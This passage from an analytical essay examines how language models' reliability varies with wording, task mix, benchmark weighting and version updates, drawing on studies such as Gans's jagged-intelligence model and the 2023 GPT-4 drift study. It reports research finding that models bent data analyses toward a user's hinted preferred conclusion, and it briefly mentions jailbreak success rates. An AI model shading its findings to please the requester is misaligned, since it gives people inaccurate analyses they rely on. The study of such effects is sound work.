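Language models often answer with some randomness, so a model may give different answers to the same question. Faghih and colleagues separated this randomness from the effect of wording by giving four models seven wordings of each question and collecting five answers to each wording. On TruthfulQA, two of Qwen3-8B's answers differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Changing the wording had a larger effect than repeating the question in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was a Llama model on SimpleQA that got only about 1% of questions right and so had little room to vary. An engineer who tests a model by repeating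 one prompt will therefore tend to overestimate its reliability for users who word their questions differently.

It's harder to be sure that the paraphrases ask the same question. In the October study, people checked 1,072 pairs of questions and agreed with the automatic check on 96.9% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark. Even small error rates add up when a model must get every version right. On GSM8K, people disagreed with the check on 2.3% of pairs. If errors fell at random at that rate, about 13% of questions with six paraphrases would include at least one that people thought asked something else. Wording changed the result on 19.7% of GSM8K questions for the median model, so faulty paraphrases could account for a good part of that.

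In the July study, the team tested this more directly by rerunning GSM8K with GPT-5 as a second check that the rewordings kept the original meaning. With this stricter filter, GPT-4.1-Mini's answer to the original wording differed from its majority answer on 1.4% of questions, down from 2.7%. For the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, the rate stayed at around 18%. The test therefore probably caused part of the apparent inconsistency of strong models on mathematics, while the inconsistency of weak models was real.

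Faulty paraphrases are a smaller problem for comparisons between models, since every model in the October study answered the same versions. A paraphrase that changed the question should have hurt all four closely matched GSM8K models. The 11.1-point difference between them is therefore stronger evidence than any one model's reliable share.

Both papers used English paraphrases from a single model, and real users' wordings are more varied. Faghih and colleagues therefore argue that their results are a conservative lower bound on the inconsistency users would meet. This is true in the sense that adding wordings can only reduce the share of tasks handled reliably. Whether an ordinary user would fail more often than the tests suggest depends on how common the troublesome wordings are, which neither study measured.

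### Small changes to an instruction

People also vary what they ask for, and a slightly different request can be much harder for a model to fulfil. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a test from IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check. One prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words on getting a good night's sleep.

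The researchers produced nine variants of each prompt. Three reword it, and three add a requirement that doesn't affect the score, such as a blank line between paragraphs. The last three slightly change the requirement or the task, for example by asking for around 450 words. A model passes the strictest version of the test only if it satisfies the original and all nine variants. The table shows the model whose score fell least among the 46 tested, the one whose score fell most in relative terms, and an older OpenAI model.

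| Prompts the model must satisfy | GPT-5 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 95.9% | 61.6% | 58.0% |
| Original and three rewordings | 90.4% | 48.4% | 41.4% |
| Original and three with an added requirement | 86.5% | 41.0% | 33.3% |
| Original and three with a changed requirement or task | 88.7% | 37.8% | 34.2% |
| All ten | 78.4% | 27.9% | 22.2% |

Only the second row measures sensitivity to wording alone, and GPT-5 lost a modest 5.5 points there. The fall to 78.4% on all ten prompts reflects different requests as well as different wording, so accounts of the study that attribute it to rephrasing alone exaggerate the effect of rephrasing.

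Scores also inevitably fall somewhat when a test requires ten successes in a row. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. It did considerably better than that, which means its failures tended to cluster on the same test cases. This is encouraging for designers, because clustered failures are easier to find in advance and assign to a person.

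The failures were less orderly in a smaller experiment by Dong and colleagues, who took 48 prompts that set a length and varied only the number of words, from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Qwen3-8B's success rate jumped up and down as the number increased, and changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many prompts fail. A user would consider these the same task and would not expect the second version to be harder.

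The models' ranking also changed. Google's Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th among the 26 open models on the original prompts and 7th when a model had to pass all ten. A buyer who chose from the original ranking would have missed one of the more dependable models.

### Hints about the desired answer

A paraphrase changes the words of a request and keeps the information. But in real organisations, a request often carries extra information that shouldn't affect the answer, such as which answer the person asking would prefer. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested whether such hints influence a model's analysis of data.

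The researchers simulated prices for medical procedures at 50 hospitals, 18 of which had gone through a merger, so they knew the merger's true effect. An analyst could recover it by comparing the change in prices at merged hospitals with the change at the others. However, the effect varied between groups and appeared only after a delay, which left room for different choices in the analysis. Fourteen models analysed the data, sometimes with neutral instructions and sometimes with a cue about the desired result. The data and the question were the same each time, and the cue contained no claim about which answer was true.

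The cues shifted the models' conclusions away from the truth. The frontier models most likely to be right under neutral instructions were often the ones that shifted most. Allen and Peterson suggest that this is because a more capable model can see more defensible ways to analyse a dataset and is better at guessing what the user hopes for. This is a working paper with one simulated task, so the link between capability and susceptibility may not hold elsewhere. Even without that link, the finding that such cues can change an analysis is a problem for a fixed rating. If a bank rated a model using neutral instructions, the rating might not apply when an executive tells the model which conclusion the board expects.

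### People are inconsistent too

One reply is that human experts would also fail a test of perfect consistency. Allen and Peterson describe a 2018 study in which 29 teams of researchers analysed the same data to answer the same question. Their estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds) to 2.93 (nearly triple the odds), where 1 means no effect. Neither expertise nor prior beliefs explained the differences.

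This is a good objection to rejecting a machine simply because it is inconsistent. None of the three studies of rewording and changed instructions gave the same prompts to people, so they can't show that models are less consistent than the people who might do the work instead. The comparison with the 29 teams is imperfect, though, because the teams were made up of different people, while the AI studies compare a model with itself. Asking one accountant the same question in eight ways would be a closer comparison. She would probably notice the repetition and give the same answer, right or wrong, and if a wording confused her, she could ask what it meant.

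If people's reliability also depends on how a question is worded, a single rating describes them badly too, so the objection doesn't justify using one for AI. Organisations rarely rely on such a rating for people. They use second opinions, supervisors and audits, which don't require anyone to know an expert's exact error rate.

### Why competence is uneven

Researchers have measured unevenness much better than they have explained it. Faghih and colleagues suggest that different wordings may cause a model to perform different internal computations, only some of which retrieve the answer, but they did not test this.

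Models have probably memorised some benchmark questions from their training text, which would make them do better on the original wording than on paraphrases. But memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because models also get some questions right only after the wording changes. In the October study, the median model correctly answered at least one rewording of 64% of the GSM8K questions it had missed in the original.

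R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues offered a broader explanation in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). Language models learn by predicting text, so they should do better on tasks and answers that are common in that text. The researchers asked GPT-4 to decode messages written with every letter shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the procedure is the same for both. In 2024 they repeated the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. It did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it still did better when the answer was likely than when it was unlikely. This helps explain why a model can do well on one question and badly on another that looks just as hard. It explains less about paraphrases, which all have the same right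 answer.

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) looks for the cause in what training rewards. Tsiokos trained small neural networks to play a prediction game with known rules. Each round showed a board of numbers in five slots, and the network had to predict the category of the next board. The right prediction depended only on the total in slot 1 and on a switch that earlier boards had turned on or off. After training, a simple classifier could read the slot 1 total from the network's internal state 97% to 98% of the time. It could read the other four totals, which did not affect the right prediction, 5% to 10% of the time.

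The networks' average error was close to zero, but on some constructed sequences their predictions were about as wrong as if they had the switch in the wrong position. They misread boards mostly when the slot 1 total was near a cutoff between categories. Giving a network the exact totals reduced these mistakes but did not eliminate them, so incomplete knowledge was only part of the cause. The study is a preliminary, single-author preprint dated 2 October 2026, and its networks are tiny compared with a commercial language model. Tsiokos says it remains to be tested whether larger systems behave the same way.

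## Why an average score misleads the user: a mathematical model

The rating of an uneven machine depends on how often each kind of case comes up. If cases of kind k make up a share w_k of the work, and the machine gets a share r_k of them right, its rating is

R = Σ w_k r_k

The rating of the air traffic software described earlier fell from about 95% to 83% when climbing aircraft became more common. At those rates, the software would make 166 mistakes in 1,000 encounters instead of 49.

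For every 10 percentage points of traffic that shift from level to climbing, the rating falls by 3.9 points, a tenth of the 39-point difference between the software's reliability in level and climbing encounters. If the software handled both equally well, the traffic mix would not affect the rating. The mix can also change which program a designer should buy. A rival program that is right 94% of the time in both kinds of encounter would rate slightly lower than this software under the old mix and much higher under the new one.

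Evaluators of language models face the same problem when they combine several tests into one score. The 2026 paper *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* weights results from four tests and acknowledges that its weights are "not uniquely correct".

An air traffic authority can count its level and climbing encounters and recalculate. Users of a general-purpose model rarely have a similar list of cases, and they usually can't tell which kind of case they are facing. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) works out what such a user should do.

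### Known answers with gaps between them

Gans places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task has one correct answer, a number. Answers vary along the line as a Brownian motion, a random path on which the difference between two answers has an average of zero and a variance equal to the distance between the tasks. Neighbouring tasks therefore tend to have similar answers, but even tasks very close together can have different ones.

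The system knows the exact answer at some points, which fall at random along the line with an average density of λ per unit of length. For a task x between two neighbouring known points, x_i and x_{i+1}, it draws a straight line between the two known answers and reads off its guess. The expected squared error of that guess is

σ²(x) = (x − x_i)(x_{i+1} − x) / (x_{i+1} − x_i)

The error is zero at the known points and greatest halfway between them, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. The maximum error is therefore 0.5 for a gap of length 2, and 2 for a gap of length 8.

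Gans adapted this framework from Carnehl and Schneider's *A Quest for Knowledge* (2021). In one of their examples, the answer to question 0 is 42. If that is all anyone knows, 42 is also the best guess for every other question, but the guess is less precise the farther a question is from question 0. If someone then discovers that the answer to question 1.2 is 41.8, the best guess for question 0.6, halfway between, becomes 41.9, and the variance of its error falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

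Gans adds a user who has to decide whether to rely on the system. Relying on it for task x is worth 1 − σ²(x)/q to her, and doing without it is worth 0. The number q is the error at which the system stops being worth using, and it is higher when mistakes do less harm or are easier to catch. The user knows λ and q but cannot see where the known points are, so she must use the system either for every task or for none.

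### Why a random task tends to fall in a long gap

Gans illustrates the user's problem with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But short spans make up 20% of the distance a person walks and long spans make up 80%, so the average span beneath her is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If she can accept an average of up to 6 metres, she would cross on the basis of the engineer's figure when she shouldn't. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It also explains why a passenger who reaches a bus stop at a random time tends to do so during one of the longer intervals between buses.

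When the known points fall at random, the gap lengths follow an exponential distribution, with density λe^(−λx) and mean 1/λ. The chance that a random task lands in a gap of length x depends on how common such gaps are and how much of the line each one covers, so we multiply the density by x. Rescaled to integrate to one, the result is λ²xe^(−λx), which has mean 2/λ. The gap around a random task is therefore, on average, twice the mean gap length.

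The rest of the derivation is short. Averaged over all positions in a gap of length X, the error is X/6. Since the gap around a random task averages 2/λ, the user's expected error is 1/(3λ), and her expected payoff is 1 − 1/(3λq). She should rely on the system only if

q ≥ 1/(3λ)

Someone who used the plain average gap of 1/λ would calculate an error of 1/(6λ), which is half the true figure. She would then approve the system for work in which mistakes are up to twice as harmful as she can accept.

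On the bridge, a walker who can accept an average of 6 metres has q = 1. The engineer's figure implies a payoff of 1 − 5/6, or +0.17, but the walker's actual payoff is 1 − 6.8/6, or −0.13. Gans thinks the same can happen in organisations when a manager sees a good benchmark average and tells staff to use a tool. The staff can then lose by relying on it for their actual tasks.

The discrepancy grows as the gaps become more uneven. Gans shows that the average gap a user experiences equals the plain average multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. The bridge's spans have a standard deviation of 3 and a mean of 5, so the multiplier is 1.36. The multiplier is 1 for evenly spaced points and 2 for points that fall at random.

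A plain average can also mislead the system's developer. Suppose the builder can add one pillar to each pair of spans. A pillar in the middle of the 8-metre span reduces the walker's average from 6.8 metres to 3.6, while one in the middle of the 2-metre span reduces it only to 6.6. The plain average falls from 5 metres to 3.3 either way, so a developer judged on that average has no reason to work on the worst gap.

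### What a larger model changes

In Gans's model, scaling up an AI system means increasing λ through more training data, computing power or better document retrieval. Doubling the number of pillars on the bridge while keeping their relative spacing shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The walker's average falls to 3.4 metres, so she can now cross. But she still spends 80% of her time on the longer spans, and her average is still 1.36 times the engineer's. Gans concludes that greater scale reduces errors without removing jaggedness, which he thinks helps explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve.

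This is correct for relative unevenness, but a user cares more about how often the error exceeds what she can tolerate. The table applies Gans's formulas to four levels of coverage. The first is half the coverage that a user who can't see the gaps needs to break even. A perfect answer is worth 1.

| Coverage compared with break-even | Tasks with error above q | Value per task if the user cannot see the gaps | Value per task if she can |
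|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 65% | 0 (she declines to use it) | 0.18 |
| Equal | 39% | 0 | 0.34 |
| Double | 12% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Four times | 1% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Doubling coverage twice from break-even reduces the share of unacceptable tasks from 39% to 1%. The model therefore gives weaker support than Gans's wording suggests for the idea that scaling leaves users facing frequent nasty surprises. For that to happen, something else must also change. People might give better systems more serious work. The share of unacceptable tasks depends only on λ multiplied by q, so if coverage doubles while the tolerable error halves, the user is no better off. Or new coverage might go mostly to areas that are already well covered. Gans mentions regions of persistently low coverage as an extension but does not solve that case.

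He models the reasoning modes that many AI systems now offer, which spend extra computation on a question before answering. He treats reasoning as a second, independent estimate of the answer with a fixed amount of noise. If the variance of that noise is 0.5, combining the two estimates cuts the error in the middle of an 8-metre span from 2 to 0.4, and in the middle of a 2-metre span from 0.5 to 0.25. The error in the longer span falls from four times the error in the shorter one to 1.6 times. Reasoning can therefore make a system more even, which adding coverage in proportion cannot do. This depends on the second estimate being as good in poorly covered areas as elsewhere. If reasoning reduced every error by the same proportion, the relative unevenness would stay the same.

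### Users who can see the gaps

The last column of the table describes a user who knows σ²(x) for each task before deciding whether to rely on the system. She uses it when the error is below q and does the other tasks without it. At break-even coverage, a user who must treat every task alike gains nothing from the system. The user who knows the error on each task relies on it for about 61% of tasks and gains an average of 0.34 per task, counting the ones she does without it. She still gains something at half the break-even coverage.

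Knowing local reliability is worth most around break-even, because a very poor system has few good areas to find and a very good one has few bad areas to avoid. Gans therefore argues that human review is most valuable when a system is almost good enough to use unchecked. In his model, a check tells the worker how reliable the system is on that task, and it is worth doing if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. At break-even, a check prevents an expected loss of 0.34 per task. A levels-of-automation model that assigns one level to the whole function loses this gain, because the machine has the same authority in the middle of a long gap as beside a known point.

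All of this assumes that the user has a perfect signal of local reliability. Gans notes that the signal's value falls towards zero as it becomes noisier, and whether current models can give a useful signal about their own weak spots is an empirical question.

### Learning where the system works

Without such a signal, a user has to learn from experience where the system is reliable. Gans models her as a statistician drawing a map. She tries a task, checks the result, gets a noisy reading of the system's error there, and uses it to update her estimates for similar tasks. In the most favourable case, she always tests the task she is least sure about. After an initial period, her uncertainty about the least understood task is then at most about

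4 × (noise in each check) × γ_t / t

where t is the number of tests and γ_t is the most that t tests could reveal about the whole map. If tasks differ in only a few ways, γ_t grows slowly and the limit falls quickly. If they differ in many ways, one test reveals little about the rest. For one kind of rough map that Gans's results cover, halving the limit takes roughly four times as many tests when tasks vary along one dimension, and 64 times as many when they vary along five.

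Gans calls this result "a speed limit on mastery", but it is an upper bound on the uncertainty that remains. It guarantees that a systematic tester will learn at least as fast as the bound implies, and doesn't prove that learning must be slow. Ordinary users may well learn more slowly, since few would deliberately try the tasks they understand least, especially when mistakes would have serious consequences. That is a reasonable guess about behaviour and does not follow from the theorem.

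Cautious users can also miss improvements, a problem Gans calls the abstention trap. Suppose a lawyer finds that a model drafts letters well but makes mistakes on tax questions, so she uses it only for letters. A new version is reliable on tax questions, but she never asks it any, so she gets no new evidence and keeps doing that work herself. Gans proves that an improvement has no value to such a user until she tries something outside the range of tasks she draws conclusions from. If the new version improves on tasks close to the ones she already gives it, she may notice and gradually use it for more.

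The trap depends on users learning only from their own delegated tasks, but the lawyer might hear about the improvement from a colleague or read about it in the news. Gans also assumes that an update never makes the system worse at any task, so that the user's ignorance is the only obstacle. If updates can make the system worse at some tasks, the lawyer's caution protects her from some harm but also makes her miss some benefits, and she may no longer be able to rely on her old map, even for letters.

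### How far the assumptions hold

Gans represents tasks on a single line because this gives exact formulas, although a line doesn't represent well everything people might ask a language model. He shows that the basic effect also holds in more dimensions. If we divide a space of tasks into regions, each containing the tasks closest to one known point, a random task is more likely to fall in a large region than in a small one. But the relationship between a region's size and the error depends on further assumptions, so the factor of two need not hold in more dimensions.

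The assumption that the system always makes the best guess its knowledge allows is also optimistic. Faghih and colleagues' rewording experiments suggest that models sometimes contain an answer they fail to give. Tsiokos's small networks still made mistakes after receiving the exact totals they had been misreading. A real system can therefore fail close to something it knows, and even a user who knew exactly what the system knows would fail to predict some of its mistakes.

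The payoff formula makes losses proportional to squared error, so only the average error matters to a user who can't see the gaps. Gans relaxes this by letting large errors cause disproportionately greater losses. For a walker, a bridge whose spans are all 7 metres has a slightly higher average error than the alternating bridge, but its largest errors are smaller. In Gans's extended model, users prefer the alternating bridge when mistakes do them little harm, but prefer the even one when the harm is great enough. Even a correctly weighted average can therefore lead some users to choose the wrong system.

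The most important assumption is that users' tasks are spread uniformly along the line. Under this assumption, longer gaps contain both larger errors and more of the user's tasks. If the walker instead spent 80% of her time on the short spans, her average would be 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 metres, and the engineer's 5 metres would be too pessimistic.

Something like that may be true of many ordinary users. Training text probably covers the subjects people write about most, which likely overlap with those they ask about most. McCoy and colleagues found that models do better when the right answer is common text, which is consistent with this. A person who asks for ordinary emails and recipes may find a model more reliable than its average score, while a specialist in an obscure area of law may find it less reliable.

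A related paper by Gans (2026), *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, states the condition more generally. An organisation's loss exceeds the benchmark's loss exactly when the tasks it uses most are those the system handles worst. The case-mix formula gives the same result. Suppose a benchmark gives equal weight to n kinds of task, and the system's error rate on kind k is e_k. Then

user's error rate − benchmark's error rate = n × Cov(w_k, e_k)

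The covariance on the right is positive if the kinds of task the user does more often tend to have higher error rates, negative if they tend to have lower ones, and zero if there is no such relationship. The January model makes it positive by construction, but in practice it has to be measured for each organisation.

### When real benchmarks have this bias

The engineer's mistake was to give each span equal weight. If she had picked random points along the bridge and averaged the lengths of the spans they fell on, she would have got 6.8 metres, with no discrepancy. A benchmark therefore misleads in the way the model describes only if it samples gaps, or something like them, instead of the tasks users bring.

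Gans argues that many well-known benchmarks do something similar. GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older collections of language tests, average their task scores with roughly equal weight. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, does not weight subjects by how often people ask about them. Chatbot Arena, where people submit their own prompts and choose between two models' answers, comes closer to sampling real use, although its visitors may want different things from a model than a hospital or a bank would.

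Other benchmarks are deliberately unrepresentative, so their averages may make a model look worse than an ordinary user would find it. Many of BIG-bench's 204 tasks are rare, and TruthfulQA's 817 questions target common misconceptions. Gans recommends reporting such tests separately, as measures of how a model does in difficult areas. Safety tests can be even further from everyday use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared the prompts in two of them with a sample of 9,089 real chatbot queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Tests that imitate attackers can be expected to differ from ordinary queries, and the comparison doesn't show how well they represent real attacks.

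Weights can also reflect the needs of the people ranking the models. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives more weight to benchmarks that distinguish well between models. This is sensible for choosing a model, but it gives less weight to a test on which all the models score about the same, even if that test covers most of a bank's work.

None of these benchmarks samples gaps. An MMLU subject is a category that the test's designers chose, and a single subject may contain many well-covered and poorly covered areas. Nobody can observe the gaps in a commercial model directly, and Gans does not estimate how uneven they are. His factor of two is a result for randomly placed points on a line, so it does not justify doubling a real model's published error rate.

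His practical suggestion, which doesn't depend on that number, is that an organisation weight a model's score in each category by that category's share of its work. Suppose a model is right on 90% of contract questions and 70% of tax questions, and a benchmark that weights them equally reports 80%. A firm whose work is 80% contracts and 20% tax should expect 86%, and one with the reverse mix should expect 74%. This requires developers to publish scores by category and firms to know what they use the model for. It also leaves out differences within a category. The tax firm has a more accurate average, but it still cannot tell which tax questions will be among the 30% the model gets wrong.

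## What a model update does to individual cases

A firm that weights a model's scores by its own mix of work gets a more accurate average, but only for the version tested. When the developer updates the model, the average may change. Results on individual cases can also change while the average stays the same, which is harder to notice. The best-known example is GPT-4 in 2023, when researchers disagreed about whether an update had made it worse.

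### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) compares how the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responded to the same prompts. OpenAI offered these as snapshots, fixed versions that developers could select by name.

The result that made headlines came from asking the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 labelled 97.6% of them correctly in March and 2.4% in June. Fortune (2023) reported that GPT-3.5 went from 7.4% to 86.8%, but wrongly described the test as repeated questions about a single number, 17077.

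The revised paper covers eight tasks and adds 500 composite numbers, which have divisors other than 1 and themselves, to the prime test. Its results for GPT-4 follow.

| Task | Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite (1,000 numbers) | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy" numbers (500 questions) | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Answered directly | 21% | 5% |
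| Opinion survey (1,506 questions) | Answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Programming problems (50) | Code ran as delivered and passed | 52% | 10% |
| Questions needing several Wikipedia searches | Exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Visual puzzles (467) | Exact match | about 25% | 27.4% |

Some of the drops in the table are probably deliberate. A company might well want its model to answer fewer sensitive questions, and GPT-4 also became harder to trick into answering them. When the researchers used a popular "jailbreak", a prompt meant to bypass a model's restrictions, the March version answered 78% of the questions and the June version answered 31%. Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

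### The objection to the prime test

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to the first version of the study. All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that called every number prime would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always called a number prime, while the June version almost always called it composite. GPT-3.5 switched in the opposite direction. The models often listed the possible divisors and then gave an answer without doing the divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were about equally bad at the task.

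The revised results largely support them. The June version of GPT-4 called nearly every number composite, which is enough to score about 50% on a test with equal numbers of primes and composites. If GPT-4's original scores on the primes still hold, we can find its scores on the composites by subtraction and then calculate how it would score on any mix of the two.

| Numbers in the test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
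|---|---|---|
| Primes only | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Composites only | about 70% | 99.8% |
| Half primes, half composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Every whole number from 1,000 to 20,000 | about 73% | about 89% |

The last row reflects the actual mix of numbers in that range, only about 11% of which are prime. With that mix, the update would look like a large improvement, although answering "composite" every time would also score 89%. The choice of cases therefore determines whether GPT-4 appears to have got much worse or much better.

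The March version's score of about 70% on composites doesn't show much ability either. About 67% of the composites in this range are divisible by 2 or 5, which anyone can see from the last digit. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a divisor below 30, which is probably why the March version did so much worse on their composites. Chen and colleagues read the March version's reasoning for eight numbers and found the logic mostly sound, with seven correct conclusions. But for 4,323, it calculated that dividing by 3 gives exactly 1,441 and then claimed there was a remainder.

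The drop in programming scores has a similar explanation. The June version added formatting marks and comments around its code, and the marks stopped the code from running as delivered. When the researchers removed the extra text, the June version of GPT-4 solved 70% of the 50 easy problems, up from 52% for the March version.

The objection applies less well to the happy-number questions. A number is happy if repeatedly summing the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. GPT-4 had to count the happy numbers in a short interval. In March, asking it to work step by step raised its accuracy from 27% to 83.6%, so the written steps seem to have helped. In June, it skipped the steps even when asked for them. Its average response shrank from about 2,160 characters to 10, and it nearly always answered 0 or 1.

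GPT-4 had also become worse at following simple instructions. When it was asked to put a yes or no answer in square brackets, it complied on 99.5% of prompts in March and 0.5% in June, because the June version capitalised the first letter of the answer. A program that looks for an exact match would reject almost every June answer, though a person would hardly notice the capital.

### Changes in capability and changes in behaviour

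Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do with a suitable prompt) from its behaviour (what it does with a particular prompt). They argue that a model gets its capabilities mainly from pre-training, a costly first stage that takes months. Fine-tuning is cheaper, and companies repeat it regularly. It affects which of those capabilities the model displays, so an update may change behaviour a great deal while leaving capability much the same. The distinction between capability and behaviour still holds, but the division between the two training stages has become less clear since 2023, because companies now use later training to teach models to reason, as OpenAI did with o1.

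When an update breaks a system, the repair depends on whether the model can still solve the problem. If it can, a new prompt may recover the old performance, but rewriting the prompt won't help if the model has lost the capability. Until someone finds the fault, the user is in the same position either way. *AI as Normal Technology* points out that people put a lot of work into finding prompts that suit their tasks, and that an application built on those prompts may stop working after an update. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University who had built data interfaces with GPT, told Scientific American that developers come to trust a certain behaviour, which then changes without their knowledge.

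Whether a change in behaviour helps or harms a user also depends on the level of automation. A programmer who copied GPT-4's code by hand could ignore the extra marks and benefit from the better solutions, but a company that ran the code automatically would have seen its success rate fall from 52% to 10%.

### Negative flips and compatibility

After an update, a model may become more accurate overall but start to fail on cases it used to get right. For example, a model that goes from 900 to 920 correct out of the same 1,000 cases may now get some of the original 900 wrong.

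| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Wrong before | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The 30 newly wrong cases are negative flips. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, divide them by the total number of cases to get the negative flip rate, here 3%. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, use a compatibility score, the share of previously right cases that stay right. Here it is 870/900, or 96.7%. If A is the old accuracy and C the compatibility score, then

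negative flip rate = A × (1 − C)

An organisation that knows only the two accuracy figures, 90% and 92%, can't work out either measure. The update could have introduced between 0 and 80 new errors.

After the GPT-4 update, accuracy on the medical exam fell by 4.2 percentage points and 12.2% of the answers changed. The negative flip rate, the share of all answers that went from right to wrong, must therefore lie between 4.2% and 8.2%, depending on how many changes were from one wrong answer to another. For GPT-3.5, accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but 27.9% of the answers changed, so the rate could be as high as about 14%.

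Some of those changes would have happened without an update, because models' answers vary randomly. Chen and colleagues checked for this on the opinion survey by running each version of GPT-3.5 twice. Between runs, 2.8% of answers changed for the March version and 7% for the June version, compared with 27% between the two versions. A negative flip rate reported without this comparison overstates the effect of an update.

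### Why more accurate models make new errors

Negative flips can occur even when the developer makes no mistake. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that had the same design and training data but started training from different random values. Both were right on 78.3% of test images, but they differed on 10.4%. If each was the only one right on half of those images, replacing one classifier with the other would introduce new errors on 5.2% of the test images without changing the overall rating. When one of these classifiers replaced a much older and weaker one, errors fell considerably, but the negative flip rate was still about 3%.

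An update can introduce errors on cases the earlier version got right because ordinary training reduces average error without regard to which cases those were. Many versions of a model can have nearly the same average error while failing on different cases. Developers can add a penalty for new errors during training. In one of Yan and colleagues' tests, a method of this kind reduced the negative flip rate, the share of cases that the old version got right and the new one got wrong, from 6.4% to 2.4% with almost no change in accuracy. The test used image classifiers, so the figures may not apply to language models. However, in 2024 Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues also found negative flips between versions of language models.

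An average also counts every error equally. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) contrasts a badly rewritten meeting note, which the user can correct, with an unauthorised action on a customer's account. In the example of 1,000 cases, suppose each of the 50 errors the update fixed had cost $1 and each of the 30 it introduced cost $100. The update would raise accuracy by two percentage points, but it would save $50 and cause $3,000 of damage.

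### When people have learned the old errors

New errors are especially harmful when they occur in cases where people have learned to trust the system. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will need to return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year she knows she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but, unknown to the doctor, makes mistakes on elderly patients.

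Suppose the old system makes 50 errors on 1,000 patients, all of them on younger patients, and the doctor checks every younger patient's prediction and catches every mistake. The new system makes 20 errors, but if they are all on elderly patients, she catches none of them. The number of wrong predictions she acts on rises from 0 to 20, even though the system makes 30 fewer errors.

Bansal and colleagues tested this effect in a game where paid online workers decided whether to label objects as defective, with recommendations from an AI called Marvin. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's recommendation, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or use a calculation that was always right but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting every recommendation would earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn where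 Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

Halfway through the 150-round game, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85% in three ways, one for each group of workers. The first group's Marvin still failed on the same kind of object. The second group's Marvin failed on only some of the objects it had failed on before, such as small blue squares, so the update introduced no new errors. The third group's Marvin started to fail on objects it had got right before. The researchers compared these groups with workers whose Marvin had no update.

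Workers with the compatible update did better than those without an update. Workers whose updated Marvin made new kinds of errors did worse than those who kept the less accurate version, because they had to learn again when to trust it. Outdated knowledge of Marvin's errors can leave a worker earning less than if she knew nothing about them. A worker who knew every weakness of the original Marvin would earn $3.20 per 100 objects. If all the new errors fell on objects where she had learned to trust Marvin, and she kept accepting its recommendations on them, she would earn 20 cents. Someone who knew nothing about Marvin and accepted every recommendation would earn $1.

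Bansal's result seems to conflict with Parasuraman's finding that people supervised a machine better when its reliability varied, but the tasks differed. Parasuraman's participants could see on a gauge every fault the machine missed. Bansal's workers had to predict where the AI, Marvin, would fail, and the update made their predictions wrong.

The game simplifies real work in ways that could exaggerate or understate the problem. The researchers assigned the correct labels at random, so workers could not develop their own judgement about the objects, whereas a doctor might notice that a prediction looked odd. But the workers learned the result of every choice at once. A doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a patient returns, which would make it harder to notice that the system has changed.

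In a separate test, Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on real data about reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, first with 200 examples and then with 5,000. The larger training sets made every classifier better at telling the two outcomes apart. Yet the compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%, so between 24% and 60% of the previously correct predictions became wrong. This was an unusually large increase in training data, and an update to a mature system would probably preserve more of the correct predictions.

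### Faults that providers found after release

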